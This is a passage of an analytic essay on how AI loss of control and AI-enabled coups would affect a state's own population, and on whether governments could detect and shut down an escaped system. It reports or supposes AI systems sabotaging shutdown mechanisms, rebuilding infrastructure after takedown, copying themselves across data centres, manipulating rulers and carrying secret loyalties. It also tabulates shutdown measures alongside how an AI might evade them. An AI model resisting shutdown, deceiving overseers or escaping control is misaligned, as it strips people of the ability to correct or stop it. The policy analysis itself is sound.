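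A made-up example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose every escape kills 1,000 people in the controlling country, and one in five also spreads and kills 20,000 people across 40 other countries. The average escape kills 1,000 people at home and 4,000 abroad, so most victims are foreign. But each foreign country loses only 100 people on average, a tenth of what the controlling country loses. A government comparing its country with any one rival would see its own population as more exposed, while an international body adding up the deaths would worry more about people in other countries.

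### Four weapons that hurt their own side

No escaped AI has killed anyone, so the best available evidence on where the harm would fall comes from other weapons. In April 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. In the main study, published in *Science* in 1994, Matthew Meselson and colleagues found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running downwind from the laboratory to the city's southern edge. Livestock died up to about 50 kilometres away. The amount released may have been less than a gram.

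The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak is the closest match for the claim that a state's own people are hit first. The victims were ordinary residents who died because they lived near a secret project meant for use against foreigners. The government then blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. But distance mattered so much there because spores drift on the wind and inhaled anthrax rarely passes from one person to another. An AI's reach depends on its network connections, so living near the data centre would be no more dangerous than living far away.

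The NotPetya malware spread quickly across borders and hit companies in the country that apparently released it. In June 2017, hackers whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread by itself from computer to computer and made their data unusable. Most of the infected machines were in Ukraine, but it also crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drugmaker Merck. In Russia, it struck the steelmaker Evraz and the state-controlled oil company Rosneft. A White House estimate put the total damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya spread partly through an exploit that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and that thieves had stolen, so a tool from their own government also helped harm American companies.

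This precedent mostly supports the view that the country that built the AI would not be hit first. The malware harmed Russian firms, but it did far more damage in the country the hackers had targeted and in countries outside the conflict. Unlike an AI agent, however, the malware couldn't choose its victims or change its methods when defenders responded. An AI agent might avoid its home country or concentrate on it, depending on its goal.

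In the other two cases, soldiers were operating the weapons themselves. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the Patriot's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software.

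The victims of the Patriot shootings were in danger because they were flying where their own side had authorised a machine to identify threats and recommend launching missiles or launch them itself. An AI given similar authority over a country's airspace would put that country's own aircraft in the same position. But the Patriot had misidentified the aircraft, and its crews wanted to protect the aircraft they hit. They could have held their fire if they had known what they were shooting at.

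In October 2007, an automated anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 14 during an exercise at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. Early press reports suggested a computer fault, but the official inquiry attributed the accident to an undetected mechanical failure. If the inquiry was right, the accident wasn't caused by a machine making a bad decision. It resembles the AI case mainly in that people near a powerful weapon had no time to react when it failed.

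In all four cases a weapon harmed its own side, so they can't show how often this happens compared with harm to enemies. Only Sverdlovsk is known to have killed civilians in the controlling country. The most important difference from an escaped AI is that none of these weapons resisted being stopped. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, built a new message board after the company had taken the first one offline.

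The weapons also didn't improve while people were trying to deal with them. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues that as an AI becomes more capable, small misalignments could compound into major deviations and safety techniques might begin to fail. A state that had learned to contain one system might therefore be unable to contain a more capable version. If such a system fought back, the precedents would understate the danger to the people trying to stop it, most of whom would be in the controlling country.

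### Is one ruler easier to fool than a parliament?

The danger at home may depend on how a country is governed. In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that dictatorships are more vulnerable to an AI that seeks power. In a highly centralised state, the AI would need to manipulate only one person, who is often paranoid and surrounded by people afraid to contradict him. In the United States, it would have to deal with Congress, the courts, state governors, the press and large companies besides the president. Harari compares the autocrat to the Roman emperor Tiberius, whose guard commander Sejanus gained enormous power by controlling the information that reached him. An AI that wrote a dictator's security briefings could have similar influence, for example by inventing a plot by the defence minister.

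One reply is that autocrats know they are targets. Rulers who fear coups often keep several intelligence services and a separate guard force, so that no single adviser can control what they know. An AI would have to fool or defeat all of them. Having several services helps only if they have separate sources of information. Even then, an AI could exploit the ruler's suspicion by turning the services against each other.

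Democracies also give some decisions to one person. The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval, and leaders often decide on intelligence and cyber operations in secret, with few people involved. In those areas, a president might be nearly as convenient a target for an AI as a dictator is.

An AI may not need to be given power if it can prevent a decision to shut it down, and divided government could make that easier. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. Christiano says that if a government took dramatic action to regain control, a person on the street might not know whether the problem was the AI itself or a government or technology company abusing AI. Opponents of the government would have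 an honest reason to resist the shutdown, since governments sometimes invent emergencies to gain power.

An example shows how large this difference could be. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of manipulating any one decision-maker. If a single ruler decides everything, the AI has a 10% chance of getting an order it wants and the same chance of blocking a shutdown. Now suppose five offices must all agree before the government acts, and the AI's chance with each is independent of the others. The AI must manipulate all five to get an order it wants, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, but it can block a shutdown by manipulating at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

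| What the AI needs | One ruler | Five offices that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| An order that gives it more power | 10% | 0.001% |
| No shutdown order | 10% | 41% |

Harari is right about the first row, but Christiano's warning concerns the second. Real democracies don't require five signatures for every emergency measure, so 41% is probably too high. Democracies could also get the better result in both rows if they required broad agreement to give an AI new powers but let a single official suspend it.

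The low figure for the five offices depends on the offices being independent. If all five use the same model to summarise intelligence and draft advice, the AI may need to corrupt only that model. A parliament with hundreds of members would then offer much less protection than its size suggests.

Autocracies also handle bad news poorly. Officials who expect punishment for a failure have a strong reason to hide it, so a ruler may learn that an AI is out of control only after it has done serious damage. The Soviet government denied the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak for over a decade, until Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role in 1992. A free press makes failures harder to conceal, but private companies can also be slow to disclose them, as OpenAI was with the German wiki.

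An autocracy seems more exposed than a democracy to an AI that captures the government from within. But if its ruler learns the truth in time, it may be less exposed to an AI that only needs the government to respond slowly. No country has faced a real case, so this comparison is based on how institutions usually behave.

Rivalry could also erase some of the democratic advantage. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that the United States can beat China in frontier AI but can't match its centralisation, and that an authoritarian state can't copy a democracy's plurality without losing control. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. If a democracy put its best AI under a small, secret command to keep ahead of a rival,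 an escaped system or an ambitious official would have fewer people to get past.

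## Does keeping control of the AI protect the population?

Secure control over an AI protects people from the AI itself, but not from an official who gives it a harmful order. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks to use force against their own citizens, and some of those people have refused. Secure control over an AI may even weaken that older protection.

### Moscow, August 1991

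On 18 August 1991, a group of Soviet leaders confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, and the next morning they announced a state of emergency. The group included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so it commanded the army, the police and the security service. They sent tanks and several thousand soldiers into Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, was holding out in the parliament building. Tens of thousands of his supporters gathered outside.

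The plotters planned to have the KGB's elite Alpha unit storm the building in the early hours of 21 August, while other troops cleared the crowd. Alpha's officers looked at the site, concluded that an assault would kill a great many people, and told their commander, Viktor Karpukhin, that they wouldn't take part. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, and Boris Gromov, a deputy interior minister, also held their troops back. Participants later disagreed about who refused first and whether a final order to attack came, but the assault never happened. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles on a nearby road. In the morning the defence minister began withdrawing the troops, and the coup collapsed.

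The plotters had more than enough firepower to take the building, but they failed because the people they needed to use it refused. An automated assault force might have had no one who could refuse.

Human refusal doesn't always stop an attack on civilians. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced and imprisoned him, and other officers led the troops, who killed at least several hundred people. A refusal has to spread widely to stop an operation, though a ruler who fears that it might spread may never give the order.

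### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. The three mechanisms it describes all require AI far more capable than today's.

Singular loyalty means AI systems openly obey one leader. A president could argue, with some justification, that military robots should follow the commander-in-chief. If developers train the robots to obey both the president and the law, without specifying which takes priority, the robots might carry out an illegal order. Forethought wants militaries to divide command over such systems so that no single person can direct enough of them to stage a coup. For example, several senior officials could have to approve an order.

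A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution but really serves someone else. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. Once AI does most of the company's research, the head could order one generation of systems to build the loyalty into the next, with no human engineer involved who might notice. The loyalty could then reach the army through systems that had passed every inspection. As safeguards, Forethought proposes independent audits with access to a model's internal workings and training data, strong security against the company's own executives, and military systems built with AI from several competing developers.

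If a few people had exclusive access to AI far better than everyone else's, they could use it to hack the army's robots, design weapons in secret, or plan a conventional takeover. They wouldn't need to control the whole army, since coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Forethought recommends sharing the most capable systems with the legislature, auditors and other parts of government, and making developers disclose what their models can do.

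One objection is that armies are cautious and would never hand over so much force to machines that one person commands. Forethought accepts that armies would be cautious in peacetime but expects them to rush if they fear losing a war. Another objection is that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could remove the safeguards first. Forethought concedes that this is a real risk, but replies that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

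The hardest objection to answer seems to be about the robots' judgement. To do what the Alpha officers did, a military AI would have to refuse an order that its commander insists is legal. Forethought admits that people may be reluctant to trust an AI with that decision, and that nobody yet knows how to write a rule for when it should refuse. If the AI wrongly refused an order during an invasion, the country could also lose the war.

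### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

States have already harmed their own residents with automated decisions they never lost control of. Two of the best-documented cases are from Australia and the Netherlands, and neither involved advanced AI.

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The software would average the student's earnings to A$500 a fortnight, so the student would seem to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight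 on benefits.

The agency then left it to the student to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were several years old. Its staff had previously looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year, but the automated scheme, at its peak, sent about that many letters a week. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

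Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging incomes in this way didn't fit the law. From 2017 a tribunal cancelled some of the debts, but the agency didn't appeal and the tribunal didn't publish those decisions, so each one helped only the person who had complained. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt of this kind was invalid, and announced refunds six months later.

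The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued parents who claimed childcare benefit. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to pick out risky applications, and one of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the model's output didn't show why a score was high. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead the authority to demand the whole benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

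An in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised in 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her managers ignored the advice, and parliament didn't see it until 2020. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The harsh repayment rule in the Dutch scandal came from officials and judges, and some families were in trouble before the model existed, so the software wasn't the main cause. But in both countries, software let a few decisions affect a very large number of people. Officials could have switched off either system at any time. People inside both governments warned that something was wrong, but their superiors carried on.

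### The tradeoff between escape and abuse

Better control over AI could make this kind of abuse easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that a would-be dictator needs a system that reliably follows a plan over many steps, and that a badly misaligned system wouldn't do this. Research that makes AI predictable enough to be safe therefore also makes it useful for a coup.

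The techniques for controlling AI also work for people with bad intentions. Developers use human feedback to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but different feedback could teach it to comply, and a small amount of further training can undo the refusals. An AI that accepts correction has the same weakness, because anyone able to correct it can also give it a new purpose.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI has a 20% chance of escaping. If it doesn't escape, there is a 10% chance that its controllers use it against the population. The total chance of harm is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%. Better control then reduces the chance of escape to 5%.

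| | Chance of escape | Chance of abuse if there is no escape | Total chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| Better control, same temptation | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Better control, more temptation | 5% | 25% | 28.75% |

In the second row, the AI is under control more often, so abuse becomes slightly more likely overall, but people are still much safer. The benefit disappears only if reliable control also makes leaders more willing to abuse the system. That could happen, since a general who doubted the robots would obey might never attempt a coup. The table treats both harms as equally bad, which they may not be.

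Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think people must choose between the two dangers. An AI could serve everyone's interests and not just its operators', or have goals limited to a particular task, which would give it less reason to seize power. Engineers could also make its goals harder to change by manipulation. They acknowledge that much of this is speculative. They put more hope in governance, because measures such as outside risk assessments, legal liability and a slower AI race can reduce both dangers at once.

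### Would a law-abiding AI refuse?

One proposed solution is an AI that obeys its operators except when they ask it to break the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for designing AI agents this way and giving them legal duties without making them legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies this separation of legal duties from legal personhood as the proposal's central innovation. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that governments should not trust agents with government power until they have verified that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to.

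Making AI follow the law could work well against a blatantly illegal order, such as one to fire on a crowd of peaceful voters. But the historical cases were less clear at the time. In Moscow, the Soviet vice-president claimed that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and cited an article of the constitution that let him take over. Yeltsin declared the takeover illegal. A law-following robot outside the parliament would have had to decide between them without knowing whether Gorbachev was ill.

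An AI that follows the law might have refused to average incomes in Australia, but its operators would have told it for years that the practice was lawful. In the Dutch case, a court supported the government's approach until 2019. A ruler who controls the legislature could also change the law before giving the order. Some preparations for a coup may not be illegal. Forethought gives the example of inserting a secret loyalty into an AI.

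An AI that can overrule its operators also seems harder to control, but this problem may be smaller than it looks because an AI can refuse an order without resisting shutdown. The Alpha officers declined to attack, but they didn't take over the government. An AI could likewise stop work and let its operators switch it off. The operators could then retrain it or replace it with a more obedient model, so the refusal would protect people only if someone else had to approve the replacement.

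Developers would still need to know that the AI's respect for the law was real, which is difficult to check in models that recognise tests. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account only a first step. Even partly reliable refusal could be useful, though, because a plotter who can't be sure the machines will obey faces some of the same uncertainty as the plotters of 1991.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

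In 2026 a dispute over who may build refusals into a military AI reached the American courts. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and wanted to bar the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the technology for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

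Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, but it argues that AI can undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases. Its objection to autonomous weapons is mostly about reliability. Fortune (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "not categorically against" them and that Congress would have to set the limits. Better technology would remove the reliability objection, but it would also make the weapons more useful for a coup.

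The Pentagon's supporters make a democratic argument of their own. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* objects to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations" once the military depends on it. Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. This is a serious point, but it assumes the law already forbids the uses that people most need protection from.

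When the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that two courts could reach opposite results because the government used two separate laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the first designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that, days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force it to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply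 Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought its motives didn't matter.

The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while other federal agencies may still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive.

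On 20 November, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that Anthropic was still a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of news coverage. That list is much broader than the two uses Anthropic says it excludes.

If the appeals ruling stands, a company that trains its models to refuse some government requests could lose military work for doing so. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes a similar argument in Anthropic's petition. Even without the ruling, a supplier's refusal is a weak substitute for soldiers who might refuse, because the Pentagon can buy from another developer. The dispute also leaves open whether Congress or a court could require such refusals. A legal requirement would answer the complaint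 that a private company is making the decision.

### If the state no longer needs its citizens

People could also lose their protection without a coup, an illegal order or an escape. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that incremental progress in AI could slowly remove human influence over the economy, the state and other systems that people depend on. This resembles passive loss of control, but it affects a whole society rather than one power grid.

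Part of the argument is that governments have less reason to serve people whose work they don't need. A state that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content, and workers can strike if it doesn't. If AI did most of the work, the state could get its money by taxing a few AI companies, and a strike would disrupt very little. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or mineral revenue tend to become less accountable. A government could become less accountable in this way even if every AI obeyed its officials perfectly.

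The comparison with oil is disputed. In a 2011 study covering many decades, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that reliance on natural resources didn't make countries more authoritarian. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. But oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, so this evidence doesn't show what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone.

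Democracies also look after pensioners, most of whom no longer work, because pensioners vote and other people care about them. Votes could still protect everyone after most jobs had disappeared. That depends on officials accepting election results, and in the past a government that ignored the results risked strikes and mutinies. Ordinary people might also use their own AI to explain policies, organise campaigns and expose abuses, provided it wasn't much worse than the government's.

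*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment or political unrest might well interrupt that progress, for example if voters demanded limits on automation while the economy still depended on people. Kulveit and colleagues also think that people can avoid losing power, but only with a substantial effort that includes regulation and international coordination. A government that already got most of its revenue from AI would have less reason to make that effort.

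## Could a government shut the system down?

A government trying to protect its people could probably shut down an escaped AI that runs in a few identifiable data centres, especially if the developer helps. If the AI has copied itself to computers around the world, no known method would reliably stop it, and the most drastic methods could kill many people. So the outcome would depend heavily on how early officials act.

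A government would have to notice the problem, decide that it is a loss of control, find where the AI is running, stop it, and restore the services people depend on. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined the US government's ability to detect and respond to such threats. In 2025, Mitre told senators that the government should have plans ready.

### Noticing the problem

Governments mostly depend on AI companies to discover that something is wrong. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), explains that detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little checking by independent evaluators. There may be nobody monitoring a model that anyone can download and modify.

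Governments have some tools of their own. Britain's AISI tests models, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to identify and report safety incidents, including loss of control, as Stix and colleagues note. But there is no agreed list of the most important capabilities or warning signs. Somani and colleagues also want governments to consider making incident reporting mandatory and to protect employees who raise the alarm.

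Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, of the Institute for Security and Technology, have proposed seven warning signs, based on a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. The signs are scheming, manipulating people, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training, and drifting away from safe behaviour over time. They found examples of all seven. In one experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's older o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced this behaviour in some models but didn't eliminate it.

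Every sign has already appeared somewhere, so an official can't conclude from a single sign that an emergency has begun. The institute's warning levels, from 0 to 5, also depend on how often the signs appear, whether they appear together and how much harm they do. Even so, the levels would have been hard to apply to the attack on Hugging Face. It began in a test, which suggests level 1, but it harmed a real company and combined several signs, which suggests level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who wrote before the attack, took no position on the current level.

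They also warn that AI may act too quickly for people to contain a problem after detecting it. The attack on Hugging Face spread within hours, while OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents. Hugging Face reacted faster than OpenAI, though it didn't know what was attacking it. Governments can find out even later. Australia didn't learn about the agent on its Medicare portal for at least ten weeks.

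### Deciding that it is a loss of control

Once officials know about an attack, they still have to work out whether a foreign state, a criminal group or an AI acting on its own is behind it. They also have to decide when to declare an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and AI companies' safety frameworks have no common threshold either.

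Vague definitions of "loss of control" make this harder. Stix and colleagues worry that if people apply the term to every misbehaving chatbot, officials may stop taking it seriously. But waiting for visible damage would also be a mistake.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). That could help officials decide who should respond, but they would still have to recognise the emergency.

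### The "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND ran four exercises, beginning in spring 2025, to see how American officials might make these decisions (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Of the 50 people who took part, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. In groups of 11 to 14, they played the president's senior national security advisers for two hours, without preparation.

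The scenario began with a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Similar attacks were reported worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and had begun to take over factories for unknown reasons.

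In the first half, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had acted alone, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A wrong guess would have been very damaging, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it.

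Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But players in every group thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down the affected machines. In the second half, all four groups wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, but others feared this would wreck equipment the country needed.

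These exercises can't show how likely such an attack is or whether any response would work. The scenario's designers had decided that the AI would already be everywhere by the second half, so it isn't surprising that players found it nearly impossible to stop. The players discussed their options without testing them, and real leaders would have had larger staffs and more than two hours. The exercises are more useful for showing what experienced people realised they lacked. Smith and colleagues plan to give future players some of the missing tools, such as a quick way to identify the attacker.

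### Finding where the AI is running

If a developer recognises its own model, it can search its records for every place where the model is running. The search can still miss something, as it did in July when OpenAI overlooked one version of its research model for six days. If the AI had copied itself to other companies' computers, the developer's records might not help at all.

A government would have less information than the developer. In RAND's exercises, the players noted that the US government has limited means of monitoring an AI's behaviour and would need information from the owners of the affected networks. They also wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect first. Without one, they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is far too broad for an engineer to use in deciding which substation to disconnect.

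The players wanted a team that could quickly study an unfamiliar AI and trace its origin. Most people with the right skills work for AI companies, so the government might need help from the company whose system had escaped. That company would know the system best but might want to play down its own responsibility. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments keep track of computing resources, which would give them some idea in advance of where a large model could run.

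### Can't someone just unplug it?

The most advanced models need large numbers of specialised chips. Data centres that hold enough of them are relatively few, hard to hide and useless without electricity. An AI might resist a shutdown command, but it couldn't stop an engineer from opening a circuit breaker unless it controlled the building or had people to defend it. If the government knew which data centres to target, it could cut their grid power and shut off their backup generators without blacking out the surrounding region.

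The best argument that a government could regain control is that it could cut power to the data centres running the system. Vermeer (2025), a RAND researcher who is sceptical of more drastic measures, partly supports this argument. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer writes that cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better than those measures when authorities can identify which ones to target.

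The argument is much weaker once the AI has spread. Vox points out that current models already run in several data centres, and that an AI trying to avoid shutdown could copy itself to any servers it could reach. Some of these might be abroad, where the controlling country couldn't order them switched off. Others might also run a hospital's records or a bank's payments. Small copies on ordinary computers would be even harder to find, though probably less capable.

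A different objection concerns people rather than hardware. Christiano warns that an AI could recruit allies and create confusion about who is to blame. RAND's exercises give this some support, because the players had trouble choosing a response even though the AI in the scenario didn't try to mislead them. Fake evidence pointing to China might have led them to prepare for the wrong conflict.

No AI is known to have done this to a government, and confusion wouldn't always prevent a shutdown. A few people with clear authority could disconnect a data centre before the public heard about the problem. Confusion would be a much bigger obstacle to a shutdown that took weeks, affected millions of people, or needed the cooperation of many companies.

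Gibbs reports that Christiano also doubts people could stop AI development in time. He thinks AI could go from having fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, and that even now "our brakes are not good enough". He therefore wants developers to stop training more capable models until they have a reliable way to slow down later. Being able to unplug the system doesn't resolve this concern, because officials may not realise in time that they need to cut the power.

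### Cutting off the internet and other drastic measures

Vermeer considers an extreme case in which an AI has spread worldwide, or is about to, and threatens a catastrophe. He asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice.

A government could explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. The electromagnetic pulse can send damaging voltages through electronic equipment, but buildings weaken it. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside to about a tenth, and data centres may be among the better-protected targets. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take roughly 150 explosions.

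The pulses might do more damage to the electricity grid than to the AI's computers. People could lose power, communications and water while the AI recovered from backups. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks the conditions that would make this option worthwhile are extremely unlikely to occur together.

Shutting down the internet might stop the AI from spreading or coordinating its copies. There are three main ways to try it:

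| Method | Who would have to act | How the AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the largest networks from announcing routes for data | Nearly all the main network operators, most of them probably outside the US | Find routes through smaller or private networks |
| Shut down the central servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | 12 operators, nine of them based in the US | Use the numerical addresses directly |
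| Disconnect internet exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites worldwide | Use satellites and private connections |

The second method looks the most feasible, because the US government might be able to take control of nine of the 12 operators quickly. Stored copies of the address records would keep many websites working at first, but after about a day most address lookups would probably fail. This might hurt the public more than the AI, because people rely on website names, while an AI could store the numeric addresses.

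Vermeer thinks physically disabling the 10 to 20 biggest internet exchange points and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But shutting the internet down completely would be impossible in any useful amount of time, because traffic has so many alternative routes.

Any of these methods could interrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run factories and utilities. The number of deaths would depend on what failed and for how long, and Vermeer doesn't estimate it. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

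A government could also release software to fight the AI. One kind would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the AI needed. Another would find and delete the AI's copies. This second kind could use entire data centres, while the escaped AI might have to steal its computing power. But no software of the second kind exists, and a program with enough freedom to defeat the AI might be hard to control afterwards.

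Vermeer concludes that current tools probably can't reliably defeat an AI that has spread worldwide. His study excludes local measures, such as cutting power to particular buildings, so it doesn't show that an escaped AI would be unstoppable at every stage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. If it is impossible, only earlier work to limit what an AI can attack would help.

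### Why leaders might wait

A shutdown that could kill people gives leaders a reason to wait until they are sure it is necessary. Suppose an alarm has a 20% chance of being genuine (all numbers here are invented). An immediate shutdown would stop the AI but kill 500 people, for example by cutting off hospitals and emergency calls. If leaders wait a day, they will know whether the alarm is genuine. Nobody will die if it is false, but if it is genuine, the AI will have spread and 2,000 people will die, including those killed by the later shutdown.

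Waiting leads to 0.2 × 2,000 = 400 deaths on average, compared with 500 from acting immediately. Leaders who care only about saving lives would therefore wait, even though 1,500 more people would die if the alarm were genuine. They would act immediately if waiting during a genuine alarm would lead to more than 2,500 deaths.

A more precise shutdown would make it easier to act early. If the shutdown killed only 50 people, acting immediately would be better than waiting if delay would lead to more than 250 deaths when the threat was real. This is a strong reason to build targeted switches before a crisis. Some of RAND's players suggested building them physically into machines, because an AI might disable a switch that worked through software. Others worried about security and civil rights, since hackers or an abusive government could use the same switches.

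Leaders may also delay a shutdown to protect themselves politically. The public would see the people it killed but not the people it saved, and an unnecessary shutdown could end a president's career. RAND's exercises suggest that fear can instead push leaders to act. The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive, but their scenario began with 26 deaths. A leader who had only a worrying report from an AI company would have much less reason to accept the harm a shutdown would cause.

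### Restoring services

After a shutdown, engineers would have to restart hospitals, banks and power stations without letting the AI back in, so they would need backups that it had never been able to reach. Players in all four of RAND's exercises wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the AI might also have compromised ordinary telephone and internet services. In that case, officials would need a separate, secure way to reach companies, foreign governments and the public.

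Recovery would be especially slow after a passive loss of control, because there might be nobody left who could run a power grid by hand. Restoring the AI from a backup might also restore the fault that caused the emergency. Power companies would therefore need to keep training people for a job they would rarely do, and that training is easy to cut from a budget.

Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life and that countries should make resilience a core part of their AI strategy. Countries can build resilience without predicting which AI will fail or why. A hospital that can operate for a week without the internet is safer during an attack, and the government has one less reason to delay a shutdown.

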